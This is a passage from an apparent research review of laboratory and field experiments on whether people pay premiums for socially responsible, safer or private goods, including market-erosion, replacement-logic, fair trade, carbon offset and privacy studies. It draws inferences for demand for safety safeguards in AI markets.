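| 400 for two buyers, 100 for four | 22.8 | 38.0 | 15.2 |

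In the richest markets, buyers paid a premium of 21.3 points for the harmless version, which still cost only 10 points more to make, so the other 11.3 points became extra profit for the seller. Bartling and colleagues suggest that buyers who choose the harmless version reveal that they are less sensitive to price, and that sellers exploit this. They treat the finding cautiously because it was unexpected. Only the increase in the richest markets was statistically significant, and there were just six of those markets. But the result shows that a high premium does not measure how much money goes into safety.

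It is also unclear how well a windfall in the laboratory represents being rich. Most participants were students, and those who reported more disposable income in their everyday lives avoided less harm in the experiment. The largest income increase also gave buyers four times the starting income of the third parties, so some buyers may have been trying to reduce that inequality rather than spending more on ethics in general.

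A second study, described in *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2020), addressed part of this problem. It involved 216 people in 18 markets, and the harm fell on a climate charity. In one version, sellers received the same increase in income as buyers, so nobody in the market became richer than anyone else. Bartling, Valero and Weber summarize the two studies as showing that higher incomes increased responsible consumption.

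### Harm that is expensive to avoid, hidden or spread thinly

Buyers chose the responsible product less often when it was more expensive to make. In another condition of the 2015 experiment, it cost 40 points more to make than the harmful product, and its market share was 24 percent. Choosing it still benefited the group as a whole, since the extra 40 points prevented 60 points of harm. But a seller had to charge at least 40 to avoid a loss, which left the buyer with at most 10, compared with 28 if the harmful product sold for 22.

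The average buyer's 5.5 points would cover only about 14 percent of that extra cost. The remaining sales depended on buyers or sellers with much stronger scruples than average. Such a minority can support a niche product for a company that wants to pay for expensive safeguards, but it does little for third parties harmed by everyone else's purchases.

Limiting what buyers knew about the harm had less effect. When this information was hidden, the responsible share was about 40 percent, close to the 44.3 percent in the standard market. Buyers seemed to make little use of ignorance as an excuse. However, everyone knew from the rules of the experiment that the possible loss was fixed at 60 points, whereas customers of an AI company have no such figure.

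AI misuse can also spread a small amount of harm over many people. In *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019) compared harm to a single person with harm spread over many. They again found substantial concern for third parties, and spreading the harm changed that concern only slightly.

FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that experiment as a successful replication of the 2015 paper and lists no others. Bartling and Weber worked on both studies, so the replication was not independent.

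### Zurich and Shanghai

The 2015 paper's second study compared participants in two cities under the same rules. The responsible product's share was 48.3 percent in Zurich and 16.3 percent in Shanghai.

When Bartling and colleagues gave people a similar choice outside a market, the two groups showed about the same concern for others, so the difference between their markets probably isn't because participants in Shanghai cared less about strangers. Across both studies, buyers in markets showed less concern than people who made a comparable decision on their own. The moral choices people make in isolation may therefore overstate how much concern they will show as customers, and the size of the error may depend on where they live.

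One possible reason is that people in the two cities have different ideas about what is acceptable in business. Bartling, Weber and Yao returned to both cities with Vanessa Valero between 2015 and 2017 for an experiment on public discussion. At the end of each session, they asked participants how socially appropriate it was to trade the harmful product. Participants in Shanghai rated it as more appropriate than those in Zurich did. This doesn't show whether their views shaped the trading, because participants may have adjusted those views after watching others trade for 24 rounds.

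When there was no discussion, the new sessions gave nearly the same market shares as before, about 50 percent in Zurich and 15 percent in Shanghai, with eight markets in each city. This is good evidence that the original results were not due to chance, although it comes from the same research group.

In the new data, the responsible share had no statistically significant trend in Zurich, where willingness to pay for third-party safety was common. In Shanghai, where it was already rare, the share fell by about 0.4 percentage points per round, which implies a drop from about 20 percent at the start to 11 percent at the end. With only two cities, the difference in trends could have many causes.

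### What eight minutes of discussion changed

Traders may hold back because they think nobody else cares. In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024), Bartling, Valero and colleagues tested whether talking helps, using three studies with 2,457 people in 187 markets. In most of the conditions with discussion, participants spent eight minutes in a group chat before they traded.

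The first study had four versions, one of them without chat. In another, everyone chatted before learning whether they would be a buyer, a seller or a third party. In the other two, people chatted after learning their roles, and the chat included either everyone or only the buyers and sellers. In the second and third studies, the harm fell on a charity that pays farmers in poor countries to plant trees, and the extra cost of the responsible product was raised to 20 points.

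| Market | Discussion | Responsible share without discussion | Responsible share with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, harm to a person | Everyone, before learning their roles | 50% | 96% |
| | Everyone, knowing their roles | 50% | 87% |
| | Buyers and sellers only | 50% | 92% |
| Shanghai, harm to a person | Everyone, before learning their roles | 15% | 59% |
| | Everyone, knowing their roles | 15% | 49% |
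| | Buyers and sellers only | 15% | 37% |
| Zurich, harm to a charity | Before trading | 50% | 79% |
| | After eight rounds of trading | 63% | 79% |
| Zurich, harm to a charity, neutral instructions | Required | 59% | 78% |
| | Reading another group's chat | 59% | 71% |
| | Optional | 59% | 62% |

The effects are very large for eight minutes of typing. Buyers and sellers generally did not use the chat to agree that the harmful product was fine, though they could have, particularly when the third parties could not object. The result also does not depend on the researchers hinting at the right answer. In the first two studies, the researchers asked people to discuss how "socially appropriate" it was to trade the harmful product. In the third, they asked people only to discuss the coming market, and the share still rose from 59 to 78 percent.

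Some of the gain came from thinking rather than talking. In an extra condition, participants spent the eight minutes writing down their views in private, which also increased the responsible share in both cities. Discussion increased it more than private writing did in Zurich, but Bartling and colleagues found no further effect in Shanghai.

The optional chat most resembles public debate about AI, which customers can ignore. Participants could stay out or leave at any time, and the responsible product's share was 62 percent, barely above the 59 percent without any chat. Low attendance does not explain the small difference, since 91 percent of participants joined. Buyers who joined chose the responsible product 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who stayed out, but this difference may be due to chance.

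Bartling and colleagues' explanation is that participants in the optional chats saw the fewest messages in favour of responsible trading, after allowing for messages against it. Questionnaires in the third study showed that discussion had little effect on people's own values. It mainly made them more confident that others supported responsible trading and would act accordingly, and the optional chat raised this confidence less than the required one did.

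The evidence that optional discussion works less well than required discussion is only suggestive. When Bartling and colleagues treated each market as one observation, the difference between the required and optional chats had a p-value of 0.081, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. Treating each buyer as an observation gave a p-value of 0.020, but buyers in the same market influence one another, so they are not independent observations.

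The effect of the optional chat may also have faded. The estimated trend falls from about 70 percent to about 54, close to where the markets without a chat ended. Required discussion also lost some of its benefit in the second study, where the responsible share fell from about 84 percent in the first eight rounds after the chat to 76 percent in the remaining 16. A brief campaign might therefore win customers for a safer product but need repeating to keep them.

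Buyers and sellers still had to share the extra cost after discussion. Averaged across conditions, the premium was about 6 points in the first study, where the extra cost was 10, and 11 and 12 points in the other two, where it was 20. Buyers thus covered 55 to 60 percent of the extra cost in each study, and sellers covered the rest. The University of Zurich's *Public Discourse Promotes Socially Responsible Behavior* cautions that the traders in each market did not differ in nationality or income as people in real markets do, and that such differences could make agreement harder.

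### What the sellers could not lose

The sellers who shared the cost in these experiments took little risk. In the standard market, they received 100 points every round whether or not they sold anything. A seller who charged 27 for the responsible product made 17 points, 23 percent less than a rival who charged 22 for the harmful one. In a real industry, that rival could spend the extra profit on a better product or a price war. In the experiment, it could only lower the price of its single unit.

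In these experiments, no seller could go bankrupt or leave the market, and no new one could enter. They can therefore show whether people in a seller's position will accept lower profits when their survival is guaranteed, but not whether responsible companies survive. They also cannot settle Shleifer's disagreement with Dewatripont and Tirole over how owners respond to falling profits, because no seller ever came close to running out of money.

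Each responsible unit also cost the same extra amount to make, so a seller with few customers was at no disadvantage. An AI company with large fixed costs for testing would be at a disadvantage if it had few customers to spread them over.

Finally, the 24 rounds of the 2015 experiment took about 90 minutes, while a monthly subscriber to an AI assistant would need two years to make as many decisions. Both products in the experiment were worth 50 points from the first round to the last. Over two years, a safer assistant might fall behind its rivals or block an urgent request, and its customers would have to decide again whether protecting strangers was worth the premium.

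## Laboratory markets in which concern for others weakened or disappeared

The buyers who kept paying a premium could choose a product that hurt nobody. In some other experiments, participants could avoid the harm only by giving up the trade, and their concern for third parties was less persistent.

The best known of these experiments is *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), in which people could take money to let a mouse die. When people decided alone, 45.9 percent took €10. In a market, 75.9 percent of sellers let the mouse die for that much or less.

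The mice were healthy but not needed for animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them all. In the market, seven buyers and nine sellers bargained over how to divide up to €20 per mouse, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. The mouse died if a buyer and a seller agreed; otherwise it lived and neither earned anything. A smaller market with one buyer and one seller gave almost the same result, with 72 percent of sellers accepting €10 or less.

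Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. The University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) gives some of their explanations, including that traders can share the guilt and can tell themselves that someone else will make the trade if they don't. For goods with no moral significance, people behaved much the same alone and in a market.

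Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. Later experiments challenged the evidence from the falling prices in the larger market and from the gap between people who decided alone and people who traded.

### Falling prices and repeated decisions

Prices in the larger mouse market fell over time. Falk and Szech took this as a further sign of moral decay, but that market had two more sellers than buyers, and a surplus of sellers tends to push down the price of any good.

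*Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) separated the two explanations in an experiment with 640 students in Innsbruck. Each market had ten traders and ran for ten rounds, with €21.40 to split per trade. In half of the markets, each trade also cancelled a €21.40 donation to UNICEF that would have paid for 100 doses of measles vaccine. In the other half, trading harmed no one.

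With six sellers and four buyers, prices fell by about 50 cents per round when trade was harmless and by about 24 cents when it cancelled donations. With six buyers and four sellers, prices rose in both cases, so a falling price is poor evidence that people care less about others.

The concern showed up in the number of trades instead. With five buyers and five sellers, traders completed 98 percent of the possible trades when nobody was harmed and 67 percent when each trade cancelled a donation. With six buyers and four sellers, the share fell only from nearly 100 percent to 93 percent.

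Sutter and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because fewer traders in the unequal markets were *pivotal*. A trader is pivotal if refusing to trade would change the total amount of harm. With five traders on each side, anyone who refuses prevents one of the five possible trades. With six buyers and four sellers, a seller who refuses still prevents a trade, but a buyer who refuses prevents nothing, since two buyers go without anyway. In the unequal markets, each extra refusal reduced the number of trades per round by about 1.1 if it came from the smaller side, but by only about 0.1, which could be chance, if it came from the larger side.

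The number of rounds may also have contributed to the gap between deciding alone and trading. People who decided alone in the mouse experiment did so once, while those in the two-person market traded for ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted a seller as willing to kill the mouse if they accepted €10 or less in any round, so sellers had ten chances to be counted as willing.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied the setting and the number of decisions separately. The 666 participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but doing so cancelled a 60-franc donation that would have paid for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the percentage who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

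| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one decision made alone with ten made in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's gap. When the number of decisions is the same in both settings, the gap disappears after one decision and shrinks to 5 points after ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reporting these comparisons was published in a journal in 2023.

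Repetition seems to matter beyond giving people more chances to give in. When each person is classified by their median decision over the ten rounds, about 57 percent accepted 10 francs or less in both settings, compared with 41 percent in a single decision.

Most of those who decided alone ten times changed their decisions between rounds. About 90 percent of them accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42 percent did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may use one good deed to justify a later lapse. Still, the percentage who accepted 10 francs or less in each round stayed stable from the first to the tenth. If AI subscribers behave the same way, many will choose the cheaper product at some point, but the safer one need not lose market share over time.

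Ziegler and colleagues also matched the number of rounds, and did find a gap. Over four rounds, 89 percent of traders in a simple market cancelled a charitable donation at least once for no more than the donation was worth, compared with 59 percent of people who decided alone. In the first round the gap was smaller, at 62 percent compared with 49 percent, and the evidence for it was weaker. So it remains unsettled whether a simple market weakens concern for others. Their main result is much clearer and comes from a market in which every trader was replaceable.

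### When someone else can always make the trade

Each of Ziegler and colleagues' markets had five buyers and five sellers, who traded anonymously for four rounds. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate two people against measles, and traders saw an on-screen reminder of this each time. Participants valued the donations. When they decided alone before the market opened, they asked for an average of €1.42 to cancel one.

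The gains from trade shrank as a round went on. In the smallest market, the first trade gave a buyer and a seller €3.80 to divide, the second €2.40, and the last three €0.60, €0.40 and €0.20. Only the first two trades were worth more than the donation they cancelled. Everyone faced the same terms for the next trade, regardless of who had made the earlier ones.

The market had three main versions. SINGLE let each person trade one unit, and MULTI let each person trade three. FULL had the same 15 units as MULTI, but any one buyer or seller could trade all of them.

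| | SINGLE | MULTI | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units available per round | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Most units one person could trade | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Units that one person's refusal was sure to prevent | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Available units traded | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| People who tried to trade the least profitable units | 16% | 32% | 83% |

If one buyer in SINGLE refuses to trade on principle, at least one donation survives, because the other four can buy only one unit each. In MULTI, the same refusal saves at least three donations. In FULL, any of the other four buyers can take all 15 units, so the buyer who refuses gives up money and UNICEF may still lose just as much. The same is true of a seller. No trader in FULL is pivotal, because one willing buyer and one willing seller are enough to cancel every donation.

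Traders in FULL behaved almost as if the donations did not exist. Every market traded all its units in a practice round without donations, and the markets in FULL still traded 99 percent of theirs once there was harm. Trading several units was not enough to cause this, because results in MULTI were close to those in SINGLE.

These percentages understate the difference, because the first 40 percent of units were worth more than the donations they cancelled. If every market traded all of those units, SINGLE traded about 59 percent of the rest, MULTI 64 percent and FULL 98 percent.

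Each of the three least profitable units gave a buyer and a seller 20 cents to share and cost UNICEF €1.50. In FULL, 83 percent of people tried to trade these units, although only 9 percent of the same people would cancel a donation for 20 cents when deciding alone.

### Excuses or a ruthless minority

A few people who cared least about the harm could have produced this result by trading after everyone else had stopped, since FULL does not limit how much they can trade. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection. The alternative explanation is the replacement logic, in which people who do care about the harm trade anyway because they expect others to.

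Unlike the other explanation, selection implies that mainly the least concerned people would trade the least profitable units. But 94 percent of the less concerned half tried to trade them, as did 72 percent of the more concerned half.

Ziegler and colleagues then ran new FULL markets made up only of people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and told the participants how they had been grouped. This excluded most of the ruthless minority, but the groups still traded 99.8 percent of the units. Groups drawn from the two extremes traded 100 percent.

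To test the replacement logic, the researchers gave traders different information about what others had done. Just before the 13th of the 15 units, some traders learned that an average of 8.5 people had tried to trade that unit in an earlier session, while others learned of a session in which nobody had. The information was accurate but selective. The session with no activity had used MULTI's rules, and traders knew that the rules in the earlier session might have differed from theirs.

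Participants who heard about the inactive session expected 3.7 fewer people to be active than those who heard about the active session. Among traders who had to move first, 44 percent of those who heard about the inactive session tried to trade the unit, compared with 70 percent of those who heard about the active one. People were thus more willing to do harm when they thought others would do it anyway.

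This is good evidence for the replacement logic, with two reservations. First, hearing that many others had traded might also make trading seem more acceptable, and the experiment cannot fully separate that effect from replacement. Second, Ziegler and colleagues asked some traders directly how likely their own behaviour was to decide whether the next unit traded. The answers did not correlate with the traders' predictions of how many others would be active, and did not predict the traders' behaviour in the same way.

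Traders in FULL still expected others to disapprove of cancelling donations. After the experiment, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how most people in their session would judge someone who cancelled a €1.50 donation for €1, and rewarded accurate answers. The average rating was "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse in all three markets, and did not differ significantly between them. Yet far fewer people followed this norm in FULL than in SINGLE.

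Some of the decline in concern persisted after the market ended. When participants from MULTI and FULL decided alone again, they wanted about 20 cents less to cancel a donation than they had before the market. They also underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations. Group discussion had the opposite effect in the earlier Zurich markets. If an AI market resembled FULL, buyers might similarly conclude from one another's purchases that nobody cares about safety.

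Other evidence suggests that a norm can sometimes stop people from using the replacement excuse. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people used the excuse when there was no norm against the selfish choice, but not when a norm marked it as immoral. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) was more cautious, calling the data consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The traders in FULL recognised a norm and broke it anyway. They may have seen the trade as only somewhat inappropriate, in which case a stronger norm might have stopped them.

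### How much a refusal is worth

The replacement logic also applies outside markets. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) put 128 people into groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Group members chose at the same time whether to take €10, and if anyone did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of people who each decided the fate of a single mouse. At least one person in every group took the money, so all the groups' mice died.

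A refusal saved the mice only if the other seven people refused too. For someone who cares only about consequences, refusing is worthwhile if

chance that the other seven refuse × value of saving the mice > €10.

If 58.6 percent of people take the money, the probability that seven others all refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2 percent. At that probability, a person would have to value the eight mice at about €4,800 to refuse. But about half of the participants thought the chance was above 10 percent, and at 10 percent a value of €100 is enough. Participants who thought their choice was more likely to matter took the money less often, so optimism probably kept some of them from taking it.

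People may lose this optimism with experience. Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a €15 donation to a children's cancer charity at stake instead of the mice. People in groups chose more selfishly the second time they made the decision, while those who decided alone did not on average.

Falk and colleagues estimate that 13.6 percent of participants in the mouse experiment would refuse the money regardless of the odds. In a market, people like this could support a small responsible product even if everyone else relied on the replacement excuse.

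### Sharing or delegating the decision

Companies also spread decisions across owners, managers and suppliers, which can make each person feel less responsible. Scharfbillig (2019) tested this in *Complementary Consumer Responsibility*, using a version of the market from the 2015 experiment, in which buyers could choose a responsible product. He added owners who shared the sellers' profits.

When the owners were passive, with nothing to decide, the responsible product's market share was 16 percentage points lower than in a market without owners. When the owners chose which seller to work with, its share was 21 points higher than with passive owners, and not significantly different from its share without owners. The increase is surprising because the owners chose sellers purely by profit and the harmful product was more profitable.

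The difference came partly from the buyers, who were less likely to buy the responsible product when owners were passive, even after allowing for prices and the products on offer. Before trading began, Scharfbillig asked participants who was responsible for the type of product sold. They held buyers less responsible when there was a passive owner than when there was none, and more responsible when the owner chose the seller. The money at stake in each trade was the same with active and passive owners, so how a company divides up its decisions can affect demand for a responsible product even if the price and the harm stay the same.

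*Social Responsibility in Market Interaction* (Irlenbusch and Saxler, 2015) separated three features of markets in an experiment with 124 pairs. If a pair traded, each person earned up to €30, and a child in need missed a school lunch that a charity would have paid for. In the first version, one person decided for both. The second required both people to agree, the third also let them see each other's previous choices, and the fourth also used words such as "buy" and "sell" in the instructions.

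Sharing the decision tended to make people more selfish, and market language had a much stronger effect in the same direction. Seeing the partner's choices made people less selfish, and a substantial number then refused to trade even when they could earn a lot. When both had to agree, either person could prevent the harm by refusing, so neither could say that someone else would make the trade anyway. That may be why information about others encouraged restraint here, while in FULL, learning that others were trading encouraged people to join in.

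### Why buyers kept paying a premium elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with those from the 24-round markets, where the responsible product kept a stable share, but the experiments differed in several ways.

Unlike buyers in the 2015 experiment, the mouse and vaccine traders had no responsible product to choose. They could avoid the harm only by earning nothing from the trade, while a buyer in the 2015 experiment who avoided it might still gain 23 points instead of 28. The lack of a responsible product may help explain why so many people accepted the death of a mouse, but it explains little about FULL, where refusing to trade one of the least profitable units cost a person only 10 cents with an equal split.

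Pivotality is the more likely explanation for FULL, where another buyer could take a harmful unit that someone turned down. In the later 30-round markets with unlimited supply, any seller could serve everyone, but buyers bought only for themselves. Choosing the harmless version therefore prevented a definite amount of harm, because it didn't lead anyone else to buy an extra harmful unit. The 2015 markets fall in between, since a later buyer might take a harmful unit that someone else had passed up.

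The harm markets were also shorter, with four rounds in the vaccine markets and ten in the two-person mouse market. Length probably matters less, since concern almost completely vanished within four rounds in FULL. The repeated charity experiment suggests that more experience would make replaceable people more selfish. But the short experiments provide little evidence about whether people would eventually organise to stop the harm.

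None of these experiments offered a responsible product to buyers who could take over one another's harmful purchases, so they don't show whether buyers would still pay a premium if they were as replaceable as those in FULL.

### How far an AI market resembles these experiments

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to AI companies and their customers is a matter of inference.

AI companies are a lot like the sellers in FULL, because a large provider with spare computing power can take on almost any customer that another company turns away. If a company loses customers because its filter blocks too many requests, its managers may conclude that the filter protects no one, since those customers will use an unfiltered rival.

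The excuse is even more tempting when the danger is deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one careless provider, much as one person in a group of eight could cause all the mice to be killed. If eight companies offer equally capable models and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping a safeguard, the chance that all eight keep it is only 43 percent.

Individual customers are less like the buyers in FULL. Most people need only one AI assistant, and when one subscriber chooses a safer service, nobody else responds by taking out a second subscription to the plain one. In this respect, individual customers resemble the buyers who kept paying a premium when supply was unlimited.

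Scarce computing power makes buyers more replaceable, as the theory of socially responsible consumers predicts. It also makes sellers less replaceable, because a company that turns a customer away can be more confident that no rival will serve them.

Even when companies have plenty of capacity, an honest customer's choice reduces misuse only by influencing what they offer, and one subscriber among millions is unlikely to change that. Participants in the groups of eight greatly overestimated their own influence. AI customers may do the same, which would support a safety premium for as long as the mistake lasts.

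Businesses that use AI are probably more replaceable than individuals. If a firm rejects a cheaper model with fewer safeguards, a competitor can adopt that model, charge less and win the firm's customers, who then use the less safe model anyway.

Ziegler and colleagues argue that restraining the worst sellers may achieve little if others can replace them. They doubt, for example, that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will solve the American opioid crisis. They suggest taxing the harmful activity or limiting how much each trader can sell. They also warn that a quota for the whole market could make people behave less ethically, because someone else can use any permit a conscientious trader leaves unused. For AI, a safeguard that every provider had to adopt would similarly weaken the excuse that a competitor would provide a harmful service anyway, since a customer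 turned away by one company could not get it from another.

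## Field evidence on premiums for responsible, private and safer goods

Shoppers' purchases are a harder test of whether people pay for responsible or safer goods than laboratory markets are. Shoppers spend their own money and usually don't know that anyone is watching, while laboratory participants mostly spend money that researchers have just given them and know that their choices will be studied. However, sales records seldom show whether the same people keep buying.

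### Whether laboratory choices predict purchases

Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler (2018), in *Fairness in Markets and Market Experiments*, tested whether people who act fairly in a laboratory market also favour fair trade products, whose certification promises poor farmers a better deal. Before the experiment, participants in Mannheim chose between a free 100-gram bar of fair trade chocolate and one or two free 125-gram bars of ordinary chocolate.

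In the laboratory, groups of four then traded for 20 rounds. Each group had one consumer, two firms and a worker who made no decisions. Each firm set a price and a wage, and the consumer bought up to ten units a round from either or both. In a little under half of the rounds, one firm paid a higher wage and charged a higher price. In those rounds, the 23 consumers who had picked fair trade chocolate bought 27 percent of their units from the higher-wage firm, compared with 11 percent for the 13 who had picked ordinary chocolate.

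After the market closed, participants also stated what they would pay for a fair trade bar of dark chocolate and for an ordinary one, knowing that their answers could commit them to a purchase. The consumers who had originally picked fair trade offered about 31 cents more for the fair trade bar, and the other consumers offered about 2 cents more.

Behaviour in the laboratory helps to identify people who favour fair trade elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to how much they will buy. Even those who gave up chocolate for the fair trade bar bought nearly three-quarters of their units from the lower-wage firm. The sample of 36 consumers is also small, and Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the effect. The responsible product's 44 percent share in a Swiss laboratory is not a forecast of its share in supermarkets.

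### Fair trade coffee in 26 supermarkets

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports two experiments in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. The experiments used the chain's two best-selling fair trade coffees, a French Roast and a cheaper blend, both sold from self-service bins.

In the first experiment, half of the stores put a fair trade label on the bins for four weeks, while the other half used a similar label that named only the brand. The groups then swapped for another four weeks. Sales were about 10 percent higher with the fair trade label, so some shoppers preferred certified coffee when it cost nothing extra.

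The second experiment tested whether they would pay for it. Stores took turns raising the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a label that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" Both coffees sold better with the label, but only the French Roast held its sales when the price went up:

| | French Roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales from the label, at the usual price | +8% | +13% |
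| Change in sales from adding $1, with the label | +2% | −30% |

The French Roast estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval running from a fall in sales of about 13 percent to a rise of about 18 percent. But even a 13 percent fall would be mild. Using past promotions, Hainmueller and colleagues estimated that when the price of an unlabelled coffee changed by 1 percent, its sales moved about 4 percent the other way. At that rate, an extra $1 would reduce French Roast sales by about a third. This benchmark is imperfect because it comes from price cuts, when shoppers may stock up.

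The label made almost no difference to how buyers of the blend reacted to the higher price. Many seem to have switched to the one other coffee that still cost $10.99. Sales of that coffee rose by about 16 percent, although the rise could be due to chance. At average sales volumes, charging the extra $1 would bring a store about $22 more a week from the French Roast and about $24 less from the blend, so charging it on both would not increase the chain's revenue.

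Little of that dollar was needed to cover the farmers' premium, which at the time was 20 cents a pound above the market price. Before the experiment, the chain had charged the same for its fair trade coffee as for similar uncertified coffee, a common practice among large American coffee retailers. These retailers presumably absorbed the extra cost, as some sellers did in the laboratory markets. A shopper who bought fair trade coffee at the same price as uncertified coffee showed a preference for it but paid nothing extra.

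The chain did not collect data on individual customers, so steady sales of the French Roast might mean that the same people kept paying $12.99, or that some left and others replaced them. Four weeks is also a short time for customers to tire of paying an extra dollar.

### Twelve years of fair trade sales

Sales figures for fair trade goods cover a much longer period. American sales grew by nearly 40 percent a year between 1999 and 2008. Worldwide, sales grew by around 30 percent a year over roughly the decade to 2011, to more than $6.6 billion a year. Ten years of growth at that rate multiplies sales by almost 14.

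The market for fair trade goods was still small in 2011, when Americans spent about $1.4 billion on them, or less than $5 each. Fair trade coffee had a little over 3 percent of the US retail coffee market but close to 20 percent of the speciality market, where prices are higher anyway.

Such growth shows that demand for an ethical label can last well beyond its novelty, but it is weak evidence that buyers kept paying a premium. Many retailers charged none, and sales also rise when more shops stock a product. The totals also don't show whether the same households kept buying. If 30 of every 1,000 households buy fair trade coffee each year for ten years, they could be the same 30 households throughout, or 300 different households that each bought it for one year. The figures also end in 2011, long before the food price rises of the early 2020s strained shoppers' budgets.

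### Carbon offsets as an optional extra

A buyer who adds a carbon offset gets the same flight or delivery as everyone else and pays extra for a project, such as planting trees, that is meant to cancel out the emissions. Apart from the buyer's small share in a stable climate, the extra payment is for other people's benefit.

Sebastian Berger and colleagues at the University of Bern analysed 63,520 bookings made on a European airline's website between August 2019 and October 2020. Skift (2022) reported that 4.46 percent of the bookings included a carbon offset. The median willingness to pay to offset a tonne of carbon dioxide was zero, and the mean was about €1. In December 2021, a permit to emit a tonne cost more than €90 in the European Union's carbon market.

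A mean this low can include a minority who pay much more. If 4.46 percent of passengers pay €20 a tonne and the rest pay nothing, the mean is 89 cents. The University of Bern's *Nahezu keine Bereitschaft zur Kompensation von privaten Flugreisen* (2022) reports that passengers who ordered a vegetarian meal were about twice as likely to offset. The cost of the offset did not affect whether passengers bought one, which suggests that most never considered buying one at any price.

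Passengers who choose to offset can be generous. *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) studied 11,159 people who bought offsets on an airline group's platform, spending about €50 each on average. A slider let them choose between cheap tree planting and expensive low-emission fuel. Offsetting one passenger's economy-class flight from Zurich to Los Angeles cost from €12.82 to €416.79.

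The platform set the slider somewhere between these extremes, and 43 percent of customers left it there. About half kept the starting position when it cost less than €50 more than the cheapest option, but nobody did when the extra cost approached €800. The platform did not assign starting positions entirely at random, so the study is not conclusive about their effect, but a seller will probably collect more for a safeguard that is included by default than for one that customers have to add.

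### Paying for the gesture

Buyers may also pay for a carbon offset without caring how much good it does. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2025) tested this in February 2020 with 255,376 visitors to one of Germany's largest online supermarkets, who did not know they were in an experiment. The standard offer was to offset 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the average emissions of a delivery, for 24 cents. The shop offered other visitors a lower price or a larger offset and paid the difference, but told only some of them that it was contributing. The table gives the percentage of customers who bought the offset.

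| Offer | Shop's contribution not mentioned | Shop's contribution mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg for 24 cents | 13.5% | No contribution |
| 2.4 kg for 12 cents | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| 2.4 kg for 6 cents | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| 4.8 kg for 24 cents | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| 9.6 kg for 24 cents | 13.3% | 16.4% |

When the shop did not mention its contribution, offsetting four times as much carbon for the same price did not attract more buyers. Customers valued the act of offsetting but not the amount of carbon offset. One explanation is "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving. Another is that many people don't know what a kilogram of carbon dioxide means.

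Customers responded more to the amount of carbon once they knew that the shop was paying too. An extra 7.2 kilograms raised the share of buyers by about 3 percentage points, and an 18-cent price cut raised it by about 5. The extra carbon therefore had the same effect as a price cut of about 11 cents, so customers valued it at about 1.5 cents a kilogram, or €15 a tonne. Rodemeier's own estimate, which combines all the offers, is €16. In a survey, customers of the same shop said they would pay an average of €238 a tonne.

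Some customers ordered more than once during the experiment and saw different offers. They became slightly more responsive to the amount of carbon, buying the offset about 2 percentage points more often when it covered more, although the evidence is borderline. They may have learned from experience what the numbers meant. But this comparison only measures how customers reacted to changing offers within a few weeks, so it doesn't show whether they kept paying for the same one.

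### Privacy for one euro

Privacy protects the buyer, so buyers might be expected to pay for it more readily than for coffee labels or carbon offsets, which mostly help other people. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2010; journal version 2012), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch tested this with 225 students in Berlin, who could each buy one DVD from either of two online stores.

Both stores sold the same films and required the customer's name, postal address and email address. One store also asked for a date of birth and monthly income, and the other for a year of birth and favourite colour. The students received a €7 subsidy and paid the rest with their own money, and the retailer and Amazon received their real data.

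When a store that asked about income was €1 cheaper than a more private store, 39 of 42 buyers chose the cheaper one. When prices were equal, 15 buyers chose the store that asked about income and 17 chose the more private one, so privacy seemed to sway almost nobody even when it cost nothing extra.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 95 percent of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, so indifference alone doesn't explain their choices. When prices were equal, all 13 customers of the more intrusive store who gave a clear rating were dissatisfied with its privacy practices. Only one student left out their income and the other answers were plausible, so buyers weren't protecting themselves by lying.

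The result at equal prices rests on 32 purchases, too few to rule out a real preference for privacy. With many more students, the share of buyers choosing the more private store might have been anywhere from about 36 to 69 percent. The result with the €1 discount is much firmer. Most of the 225 students bought nothing, but fewer than 9 percent of those gave privacy or lack of trust as their main reason, so the count can't have missed many of the most cautious students for that reason.

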